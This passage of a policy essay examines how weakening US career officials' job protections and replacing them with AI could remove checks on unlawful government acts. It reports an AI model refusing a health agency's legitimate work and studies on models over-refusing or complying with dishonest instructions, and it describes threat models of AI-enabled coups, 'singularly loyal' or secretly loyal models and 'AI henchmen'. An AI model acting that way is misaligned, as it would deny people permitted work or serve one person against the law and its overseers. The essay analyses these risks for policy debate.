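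But an administration can often get around an open refusal without firing anyone, as the Justice Department did with Reuveni's brief. Dismissal matters more when officials covertly stall, because a superior cannot override that.

As a compromise, the law could make covert obstruction easier to punish while protecting an official who refuses openly, in writing and on legal grounds. The schedule instead weakens protection for open refusals, because an official moved into it can no longer ask anyone outside her agency to enforce the existing ban on punishing such refusals.

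### Signs that separate the two uses

The motive for a dismissal is hard to prove, but outsiders can often find out some of the circumstances.

| | More like ordinary control | More like removing a check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is dismissed | Managers of a failing programme, or leaders whom new governments usually replace | People whose signature, legal advice or investigation an act needs |
| After what | Documented poor work, or refusal of a clearly lawful order | A legal objection, a report of wrongdoing or a truthful statement to a judge |
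| Reasons | Specific, and open to checking | None, or reasons at odds with recent appraisals |
| Who reviews it | Someone outside the chain of command | The agency that made the dismissal, or nobody |
| Who comes next | An experienced person, chosen openly | A loyalist, or no one |

Reuveni's dismissal matches the right-hand column in most respects. He was a lawyer who had just refused to give the department a signature it wanted, and a political appointee had called him a "top notched" litigator two weeks earlier. But the department did give reasons when it put him on leave, whereas it cited only Article II when it fired Maurene Comey. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Comey v. DOJ* (2026) records that her office had assigned her another high-profile matter the day before, which is hard to reconcile with doubts about her work.

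The mass dismissal of probationary employees in early 2025 looks different from firings aimed at officials who could block unlawful acts, because agencies chose people who were new and easy to remove, whether or not they had that power.

A recent Hungarian case is harder to classify. In May 2026 the government of Péter Magyar, who had defeated Orbán, dismissed the administrative state secretaries of all 13 ministries one day after taking over. According to Daily News Hungary, these officials have no fixed term and normally stay when governments change, and almost every major ministry decision passes through them. They could therefore have blocked the new ministers' decisions, but they had not had time to refuse any, and Magyar's supporters could argue that Orbán's government had chosen them for loyalty. The best evidence of Magyar's intentions will be whom he appoints and whether those officials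 can refuse him and keep their jobs.

Officials moved into Schedule Policy/Career have less access to outside review than officials fired under Article II of the Constitution. The Merit Systems Protection Board will not review Article II removals of immigration judges, but its *Case Report March 27 2026* (2026) explains that an agency cannot end the board's jurisdiction just by citing Article II. An employee fired that way can at least ask the board to decide whether the statute protects her, while an official moved into Schedule Policy/Career cannot appeal at all.

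These signs don't help when officials comply out of fear, because there is no dismissal to examine. Investigators could instead count written legal objections, certifying officers' requests for rulings on payments, and referrals to inspectors general. If these counts fell while judges kept finding as many agency actions unlawful, fear of dismissal would be a likely explanation.

### How lawful steps can remove a check

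A government can weaken the officials who can block unlawful acts without breaking any law. Suppose an appointee wants to pay for a project with money that Congress set aside for something else, and needs five officials to sign off. The programme manager has accepted an offer to resign. The president has put the budget officer and the agency's lawyer in Schedule Policy/Career, and both have since retired. The certifying officer has taken a transfer, and the finance chief has moved to a private firm. If the courts uphold the schedule, all of these steps could be legal.

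If each successor is certain to sign, the act's chance of passing rises from 17 per cent to 24 after the first replacement, then to 34, 49, 70 and finally 100. The first replacement adds 7 percentage points and the last adds 30. Someone who judged each replacement separately would see the least reason for alarm at the start, when the replacements would be easiest to stop.

Courts judge them one at a time. If the lawyer sued, a judge would ask whether her conversion was lawful, not whether anyone still in the agency would turn down an illegal payment. An official who resigned voluntarily would probably have no case. The problem is more than hypothetical, because Bednar found many attorneys and managers of budgets and procurement in the June order's appendix.

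Political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joe Wright describe a similar sequence on a national scale in an essay republished by ZME Science. They argue that elected leaders who dismantle democracy typically take control of the bureaucracy as one of several steps, and cite Hungary, Venezuela and Benin. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government dismissed officials who had signed a petition for a vote on removing him. But they chose countries where democracy had declined, so their examples don't show how often easier dismissal leads to such a decline, and the US states that adopted at-will employment are still democracies.

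Courts, Congress and the press can still stop an unlawful act that every official has approved, but they usually act later and depend on officials for information. The judge in Abrego Garcia's case learned from an immigration official's written admission that his deportation was a mistake, and Reuveni confirmed it in court. If government lawyers conclude from Reuveni's dismissal that they should admit less, judges will find such mistakes later or miss them.

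## What replacing officials with AI would add

An appointee who fires an official usually still needs someone to do the work. Hiring a replacement takes time, and Mullins (2026), in *How to Fix the Civil Service*, calls federal hiring "an arduous and ineffective nightmare". The replacement then has to learn the job, and the predecessor's knowledge may be gone. Mullins reports that a quarter of the staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a fifth at the Securities and Exchange Commission have left. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, argues that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size.

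The successor may also refuse on grounds of conscience. The Justice Department had promoted Erez Reuveni, for instance, only weeks before he refused to sign its brief, and he went to Congress after it fired him. An administration can screen candidates for loyalty, but this shrinks the pool, and a candidate's opinion of the president's policies doesn't reliably predict whether she would mislead a judge for him.

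### Changing the instruction instead of the people

Replacing officials with AI could remove several of these limits at once. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made this argument in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), early in Trump's second term, after reports that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, was running government data through AI programs. They point out that a president's orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. These officials act as "ballast" because there are so many of them and they stay when presidents leave. To change direction, a president has to persuade or replace tens of thousands of people, whereas if AI systems made the decisions, he could rewrite their instructions.

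A welfare programme, for example, could start to favour one group "with a single prompt change". An immigration agency could change whom it investigates, and a regulator could turn its attention towards or away from a company.

None of this has to be illegal. Statutes always leave some discretion to the people who carry them out, and thousands of officials now share it. If AI replaced these officials, whoever writes its instructions would have most of that discretion.

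The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that the real limit on presidents has been practical, because one person cannot supervise the whole federal bureaucracy. He imagines an AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo through it, so the president could in effect have an opinion on wetlands permits or organic food labels without having thought about them. Staff would occasionally check a sample of the decisions with the president.

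Schneier and Sanders probably overstate how easy the change would be. Agencies buy different systems from different companies, and a new instruction can have side effects that nobody notices without testing. An auditor could also find the text of an instruction to favour one group, whereas a bias spread across a thousand officials' judgements leaves no such evidence.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the leader would really be in control. It argues that systems that decide what to report and how to draft it can cut a ruler off from bad news. Its example is an Australian scheme that automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove that they did not owe the money. According to the paper, the scheme shielded the cabinet from the consequences until the scale of the injustice forced a public inquiry, whereas complaints would have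 overwhelmed a manual system much sooner. That comparison is hard to test. The two arguments are compatible, because a leader could redirect an automated agency in a day and still take years to learn what it had done.

### A workforce loyal to one person

Schneier and Sanders are mainly concerned with discretion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider illegal instructions. They argue that a leader could replace officials with AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they follow the instructions of one person or a small group above all else.

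Even dictators now depend on other people, who can delay an order, refuse it or tell the press. One example of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next in line carried out the order. The prosecutor was still dismissed, but the refusals warned the country that something was wrong, which an obedient AI system would not have done.

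In one scenario described by Davidson and colleagues, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put his directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead and the courts allow it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about such systems in the military, but they are also especially concerned about them in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

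They do not expect this kind of loyalty by default, because they think there will be pressure to make government AI follow the law. But it is hard to specify what following the law requires. The president has legitimate authority over the executive branch, and it is unclear how much legal risk an AI system should accept or whom it should obey when a court and the president disagree. AI systems also tend to know less about the circumstances than an official would, which makes them easier to mislead.

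*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that break the law whenever doing so serves the person they work for. Fear of prosecution, perhaps under the next president, can deter an official from obeying an illegal order, but it would not deter an AI system. A henchman would still avoid crimes likely to get its principal into trouble, so its unlawful acts would tend to be the ones outsiders were least likely to discover.

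Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as public administration and military strategy. A coup might require AI that capable, but weakening one official's power to block a payment would only require a system that reviews payments well enough for the agency to stop relying on her.

### Human and AI replacements compared

| | Human successor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
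| Supply | One person per job, after a slow search | As many copies as the agency can pay to run |
| Competence | Has to learn the job, but can notice what the files leave out | The same skills and the same blind spots in every copy |
| Refusal | Varies with conscience, legal knowledge and fear | Depends on how the developer and the agency set it up |
| Leaks | Can go to Congress, an inspector general or the press | None by default, though the people who run it can still talk |
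| Speed | Weeks or months to dismiss and hire | Minutes to change an instruction, but much longer to build and test the system |
| Cost | A salary for each person | High at first, then low for each extra copy |
| Records | Emails, memos and what people remember | Potentially every instruction and output, if the agency keeps the logs |
| Reversal by the next president | Slow, because the old officials have moved on and others hold their jobs | Quick for the instructions, slow for the lost staff and expertise |

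The savings from replacing officials with AI are mostly hypothetical so far. *AI in Government*, an essay on Schneier's website, found that DOGE had saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation.

The two kinds of replacement differ most in their effect on leaks. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars, notes that conscientious employees and officers exposed the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The scholars expect the government to design its AI systems to keep secrets, and officials who know this may give those systems their most controversial work.

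Replacing officials with AI could leave a better record of the instructions an agency gives. A superior told Reuveni to use the phone instead of email where possible, but an agency cannot direct an AI system without putting the instruction into some recorded form. An investigator with access to the logs might learn more from them than from interviewing officials. But the agency controls the logs, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

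On his first day, the next president could cancel the instructions his predecessor gave the AI systems, which is much faster than replacing thousands of loyalists. But he would inherit a government that follows its instructions, and he might prefer to keep it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader who worries about successors having this power might agree to limits now, to bind those he does not trust.

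### Five signatures from one model

In the five sign-off model, an act goes ahead only if all five officials approve it. If each official decides independently and has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful act, the act passes 17 per cent of the time. If five copies of one AI model replace them, the copies all refuse or all approve, so the result depends heavily on how that model behaves. With the same 30 per cent chance of refusal, the act passes 70 per cent of the time, because the other four signatures add no further check.

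But a model could also be much stricter than the officials. If it refuses 90 per cent of unlawful acts, only 10 per cent go through. One model is a stronger check than the five officials if it refuses more than about 83 per cent.

The table adds lawful acts, on the earlier assumption that each official wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them.

| Who signs | Unlawful acts that pass | Lawful acts that pass |
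|---|---|---|
| Five independent officials | 17% | 77% |
| Five copies of a model with the same refusal rates | 70% | 95% |
| Five copies of a model that refuses 90% of unlawful and 5% of lawful acts | 10% | 95% |
| Five copies of a model that never refuses | 100% | 100% |
| Four copies that never refuse and one official | 70% | 95% |

The third row is better than the first on both measures, and the fourth removes the check completely. The difference between the third and fourth rows is a design choice, so the result depends on who sets the model's behaviour. If an appointee has an even chance of getting someone to switch off the strict model's refusals, unlawful acts pass 55 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. With human officials, the appointee would have to overcome each refusal separately.

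Correlation also matters across offices. If an administration attempts the same unlawful act in 100 offices, each with its own five independent officials, it succeeds in about 17 of them, and people in the other 83 know that somebody refused. If one model replaces all these officials, the administration has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding in all 100 offices and otherwise succeeds in none.

Copies of a model would not always agree, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions and an agency could give each copy a different role. Five copies are therefore a somewhat better check than one, but an appointee who is refused can also try again. If each attempt is independent and he needs only one approval, a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of approving the act at least once in ten attempts. Using models from several companies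 would help more. If two models each refused independently 30 per cent of the time and both had to approve, the act would pass 49 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because companies train their models in similar ways.

Tests of how often a model refuses requests are not conclusive. *The Dictatorship Eval* points out that talking to the public version of a model does not reveal whether the head of the company can change it at will, and that a model may refuse an ordinary request but still give in to a determined user.

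An AI's refusals do not always protect the public. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the authority behind the rules is illegitimate. Such a model might help an appointee write an unlawful gag order and then refuse to help an official evade it.

### Laws that require a human decision

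Many statutes assign a decision to a particular officer, and an agency cannot lawfully give that decision to software instead. A certifying officer, for example, has to approve payments and is personally liable for mistakes.

This keeps the requirement for the officer's signature but doesn't ensure that she judges each payment herself. If an AI system has already marked thousands of payments as legal, she may have time to look closely at only a few. Rozenshtein warns that requirements to keep a "human in the loop" could turn into rubber-stamping. Five officers who all rely on the same system's legal analysis would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of passing would be closer to 70 per cent than to 17.

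Personal liability still gives the officer a reason to check what she signs, so a human signature is a better safeguard if she has her own sources of information, enough time and a secure job. Schedule Policy/Career removes that job security. If AI systems that never refuse provide the other four sign-offs, and fear of dismissal has cut her chance of refusing to 10 per cent, the act is approved 90 per cent of the time.

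O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, wants Congress to go further and pass a statute banning certain AI systems from sensitive functions unless Congress approves a particular system by law. These functions might include criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. The proposal is based on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. O'Keefe reasons that one bad official can do only limited harm, while one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so its design could matter as much as the choice of a department head. The proposal directly addresses the problem of correlated refusal, because outsiders would have to approve the system before anyone copies it. But the president could veto the bill, and O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked.

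### Whether courts could keep up

Courts might find it easier to stop one unlawful system than thousands of unlawful decisions by different officials. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* warns agencies that a ruling against one AI-assisted action could cast doubt on years of enforcement that relied on the same system. That risk gives agencies a practical reason to keep their systems lawful.

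However, a court can act only if someone sues, and that person needs to know what happened. The judge in Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case learned that the deportation was an error because an immigration official admitted it. An AI system would make such an admission only if its designers and operators allowed it to. The Lawfare scholars add that AI systems could act too fast for a judge to intervene, so the people harmed would have to seek compensation afterwards, which is hard to get from the federal government.

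Designers could instead make courts stronger. The same scholars ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically or report suspected abuses to Congress. An administration that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to buy such a system unless a statute required it.

### The people and companies behind the system

The people who install an AI system, write its instructions and control access to it can refuse or leak like anyone else, but there may be few of them. If each person refuses 30 per cent of the time and can be replaced once, an appointee who needs one engineer to change the system gets his way 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when he needs five officials to agree. The engineer's job may not be secure either, since the White House budget office put digital services staff on its Schedule F list in 2020.

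The company that supplies the model can also object. Davidson and colleagues see the company's terms of service as a useful check, because the government cannot change them on its own. Schneier and Sanders are less hopeful, because AI companies want the government's favour and political leaders can coerce them.

A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested this. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, O'Keefe reports. The case intensified a debate over how the government may use AI and who decides which uses are lawful. It suggests that a company can resist for a while if a court supports it.

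But the government may not need the company's consent. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Meta's Llama model to sort federal employees' replies to the January 2025 resignation offer. Meta could not stop this because it had released the model openly. The government could also switch to a more compliant supplier, much as the Justice Department found another lawyer to sign Reuveni's brief.

Relying on companies is also dangerous because they can change their models in ways the public cannot see. Davidson and colleagues warn that an executive could make a model secretly loyal to himself. That executive would be unelected and, unlike a career official, would not have sworn an oath to the Constitution.

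### The case for a responsive government

Schneier and Sanders accept that, in theory, AI could help new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. This could be valuable, because in the sign-off model five copies of one AI system wrongly block far fewer lawful acts than five officials. Supporters of Schedule Policy/Career want officials who carry out lawful policies, and its critics want officials who refuse illegal orders. A well-designed AI system might do both better than people. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that, with the right design rules, agencies could use AI and still hold people accountable for its decisions.

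The case for obedience to the president in particular is weaker, and Rozenshtein rejects it. The Supreme Court has stressed that the whole nation elects the president, so a system that applied his preferences to millions of decisions might seem to make government as accountable to voters as possible. But voters also elect Congress, which writes laws on the assumption that people will enforce them. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every visa overstay and starts a case against each person. The president would be enforcing the law as written, but more harshly than Congress intended, because Congress expected officials to concentrate on serious cases.

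*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports survey experiments in which descriptions of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control over it.

A president who only wanted lawful policies carried out faster would lose little by letting an independent body set and audit how an AI system responds to illegal orders. He could reasonably object that the body might treat its own political views as law when the law is unclear. It would be harder to explain why he also insisted on controlling how the system responded to plainly illegal orders.

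### Whether AI substitution needs Schedule Policy/Career

Agencies can adopt AI without reclassifying anyone's job. They reported 3,611 uses of it in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* argues that power is shifting "cubicle by cubicle" through the "mundane automation of bureaucracy". "Coup" is a strong word for software that may only process forms, but the article is right that this shift requires no formal change in anyone's employment.

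If the president had never converted the job of the GS-15 supervisor whose analysts draft regulations, her agency could still have an AI system write the drafts and send them straight to an appointee. She would keep her title, her salary and her right to appeal against dismissal, but she would not see the drafts in time to warn anyone that a rule would fail in court. She could not normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board over losing this work if her grade and pay stayed the same. If she thought the agency was punishing her for whistleblowing, she could complain to the Office of Special Counsel, but she would have to show more than that AI now did her work.

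The agency could later lay off some of her team, since automation could create the lack of work or the reorganisation that justifies a layoff.

This route works best against officials whose influence comes from advice and drafting. It works less well against a certifying officer, because the agency still needs a signature from her or someone else with the same authority. To remove her, the agency would need a charge it could prove, a conversion or an Article II firing.

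Schedule Policy/Career could still make it easier to replace officials with AI. The June 2026 list includes attorneys and managers of procurement, budgets and human resources. They may have to buy an AI system, pay for it, review its legality or reassign the staff it replaces, so they are in a position to object, and they can now lose their jobs for objecting.

AI could make the schedule more dangerous. OPM does not expect the schedule to cause a loss of good staff, mainly because a president needs capable officials to carry out his agenda. That need restrains firings as long as only people can do the work. The more of the work an AI system can do, the less an administration loses by firing an experienced official who objects.

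## How far AI has taken over federal work, and whether it could refuse unlawful orders

Public records suggest that in late 2026 federal AI mostly helps officials and rarely makes decisions for them. But those records are least complete for the systems that would matter most, including the military's and DOGE's.

### What the official inventories count

Civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts roughly 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 mainly because the agency began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or had not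 started.

The inventory's closest category to decisions that AI has taken over is "high-impact", which covers uses where AI is "the principal basis" for a significant decision. Agencies applied the label to 445 uses, about 12 per cent of the total. An official may still sign off on each of those decisions, so the figure could overstate how often AI decides.

The number of uses that agencies class as risky could also understate AI's role in federal work. Suppose a benefits examiner receives an AI recommendation with every claim and follows it 98 times in 100. Her agency can argue that her own judgement is the principal basis for each decision, and so leave the use out of the risky category. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was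 that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 OPM advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the risky category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Agencies must test and monitor AI uses labelled high-impact, or stop them. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of such uses.

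The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also does not require agencies to list many off-the-shelf products individually unless the use is high-impact. The inventory might therefore not show that a certifying officer asked a chatbot whether a payment is legal. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot.

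The same official, Eric Ueland, suggested using AI to check that policy documents match "presidential intent", and some agencies have started doing this. FedScoop found two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The tools flag documents, and there is no sign in the inventory entries that they cancel grants themselves. They are a small step towards the system Rozenshtein imagined, in which every memo passes through a model of the president's views.

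### DOGE's tools for contracts, rules and staff

DOGE's AI tools are also missing from the inventories, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the press. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used a language model to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the model had marked more than 2,000 contracts, although it read only the opening pages of each and badly overstated the value of some. The engineer told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply doing what his code suggested. By then the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, but it is unclear how much the tool influenced those decisions.

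A second tool came closer to replacing officials' judgement. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE wanted AI to go through about 200,000 federal regulations, find those that no statute required and help eliminate half of the total. According to a DOGE presentation, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times. Deciding whether a statute requires a rule is a large part of what the GS-15 supervisor's regulatory analysts do. An agency head would still have to approve each repeal, and a court could ask for the reasons.

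DOGE's use of AI on the workforce is harder to trace. It used Meta's Llama to sort replies to the resignation offer, and it reportedly planned to have AI read employees' emails about their week's work and assess whether their jobs were necessary. No dismissal is publicly known to have been based on such an assessment.

### The 2026 automation playbook

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, published its *Federal EOA Playbook* in June 2026. The playbook is a guide to cutting workload through "elimination, optimization and automation" (EOA). It starts from the premise that agencies have already reduced their staff and now have to deal with the work left behind. Its example goals include targets for reducing employees and contractors.

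Most of the automation the guide describes is ordinary rule-based software. For example, contracting officers must determine whether a bidder is a responsible company, so they look up each bidder in two government databases and summarise what they find. A program could do the searching and save an estimated 4,000 hours a year, leaving the officer to make the determination. The guide asks managers choosing a technology whether the task needs "situational human judgment", and it suggests AI tools for some tasks that do.

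GSA estimates that its own automation saved more than two million hours between 2019 and 2025, and it aims to shift another million hours from low-value to high-value work over two years. A million hours is about a year's work for 480 people. But GSA calculates the savings before it deploys each project, and nobody has audited them.

The guide's case study is GSA's finance office, which shrank from 450 full-time posts to 343 between 2018 and 2020. The office stopped hiring for two years, dropped unneeded reports, simplified 45 processes and built more than 20 software robots. It also got better at certifying funds on time, and its staff survey scores rose. This case is the best-documented link between automation and a smaller federal office, but it predates today's AI, and the office shed the posts through attrition.

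The office also abolished second-level financial reviews because they were redundant and found no discrepancies, a saving that matters more for gatekeepers. That may have been sensible, but a review can also find nothing because people know that someone will check. The hours saved do not show which explanation is right.

### Whether AI has replaced anyone

The evidence suggests that agencies lose staff first and then turn to AI. No published case shows an agency dismissing officials because an AI system had taken over their decisions.

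In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people involved. Rojas's remarks show how staff cuts can remove human review without anyone deciding that the review was unnecessary. But he was describing IT work and a plan that is still developing, so his remarks are not evidence that AI decides anyone's benefits or grants.

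### Who controls how a model behaves

An AI system's response to an unlawful order depends on several parties. The developer trains the model and can add filters that block some requests. The contract may forbid certain uses. The agency writes instructions for the model and decides which data and tools it can use.

The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the contractual limits on Claude Gov's use, and no direct view of what the Defense Department does with the model. These facts are undisputed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

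The government has tried to use its purchasing to influence how developers shape their models. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers. OMB's guidance, issued in December 2025, relies mainly on contract terms and on documents from the seller, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

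The order makes an exception for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, so an agency can instruct a neutral model to search grants for ideas the president dislikes. The order limits what companies put into a model but does little to limit officials' instructions, and it does not mention unlawful ones.

GSA went further in March, when it circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the clause would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies". Companies would not have had to retrain their models, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New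 Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), so it is unclear how the clause would have treated a refusal that came from training. A refusal to break the law might still have been allowed, since obeying the law is not really a discretionary policy.

GSA removed both provisions in June. Under the revised draft, the contract defines what the government may use the system for, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

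### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has pressed the same demand harder. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract it signs.

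Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He told them the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and the designation followed.

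The courts have since disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down the designation and the wider bans. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

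The dispute was about contract terms, and Claude did not refuse an order during it. The department said it wanted only lawful uses. But the term leaves the department to judge what is lawful, and a company that cannot see how its model is used cannot tell if the department gets it wrong.

If, under the appeals court's reasoning, a model that might stop during an operation is a security risk, the government could argue in other disputes that a model trained to stop when it judges an order illegal is one too.

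### AI designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge demands them. The agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. At present the law places duties on people and organisations, and treats an AI agent as their tool. The proposal would give the agent legal duties of its own without giving it rights. The government might also have to show that its agents follow the law before it deploys them.

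Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that describes how the company wants the model to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check that power, and whether the action depends on concealment.

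This is close to the role that career officials play as gatekeepers, but with two gaps. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, but some specialised ones, which it does not name, do not fully fit it. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Claude could decline to write the brief that Erez Reuveni would not sign, but it could not then go to Congress as he did.

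### Whether models refuse in practice

A model may not follow the rules written for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis and colleagues, offers the closest comparison between people and AI. In their experiments, participants asked either another person or a language model to report die rolls or income for them, with money to be gained by lying. When the instructions were openly dishonest, the models complied much more often than the people. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating, especially when they named the dishonest act. The models tested are now old, and misreporting a die roll is very different from carrying out an illegal deportation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI would refuse unlawful orders as often as an official would.

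The best-documented refusals inside the government blocked legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how the company had handled the problem. The episode confirms that a model used in a federal office can still refuse requests, and that a company can remove those refusals when the customer complains, as was right in this case. No public record shows a model refusing an unlawful order from a federal official.

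### Three objections

Joel Thayer of the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the department needs certainty from a supplier it depends on. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's two restrictions, because Congress had not banned everything they covered and voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers. The objection is weaker against law-following AI, whose limits come from Congress and the Constitution. Its strength against Claude's constitution is somewhere in between, because Anthropic wrote the test and "illegitimate" is broader than "illegal".

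Models also make mistakes about the law, and some legal questions have no settled answer. An AI system handling an agency's purchasing in March 2026 would have had to either carry out or refuse the order to cut off Anthropic. One court later found a designation of the company unlawful and another upheld one, on largely the same events. A model may also lack the facts. To object to the brief in Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case, it would have needed information showing that the record contained no evidence for the claim about terrorism, and the person giving the instruction could have told it otherwise.

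Most orders are lawful, so even a fairly accurate model would usually be wrong when it refused one. The strict model from the earlier example refuses 90 per cent of unlawful acts and 5 per cent of lawful ones. If an administration attempts 100 lawful acts for every unlawful one, about 85 per cent of that model's refusals will be wrong. Officials would soon learn to ignore the refusals or look for a way round them.

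The hardest objection to answer is that the government can buy another company's model. Lin's ruling stopped the department from punishing Anthropic but left it free to choose another supplier. By June 2026 the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems, according to its chief technology officer, whose remarks to reporters were covered by MeriTalk. One company's refusals protect the public only while the agency keeps using its model. A law that applied to every supplier, such as the one O'Keefe and his co-authors propose, would stop suppliers from gaining an advantage by offering more obedient models, but the president could veto it.

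### Safeguards inside the agency

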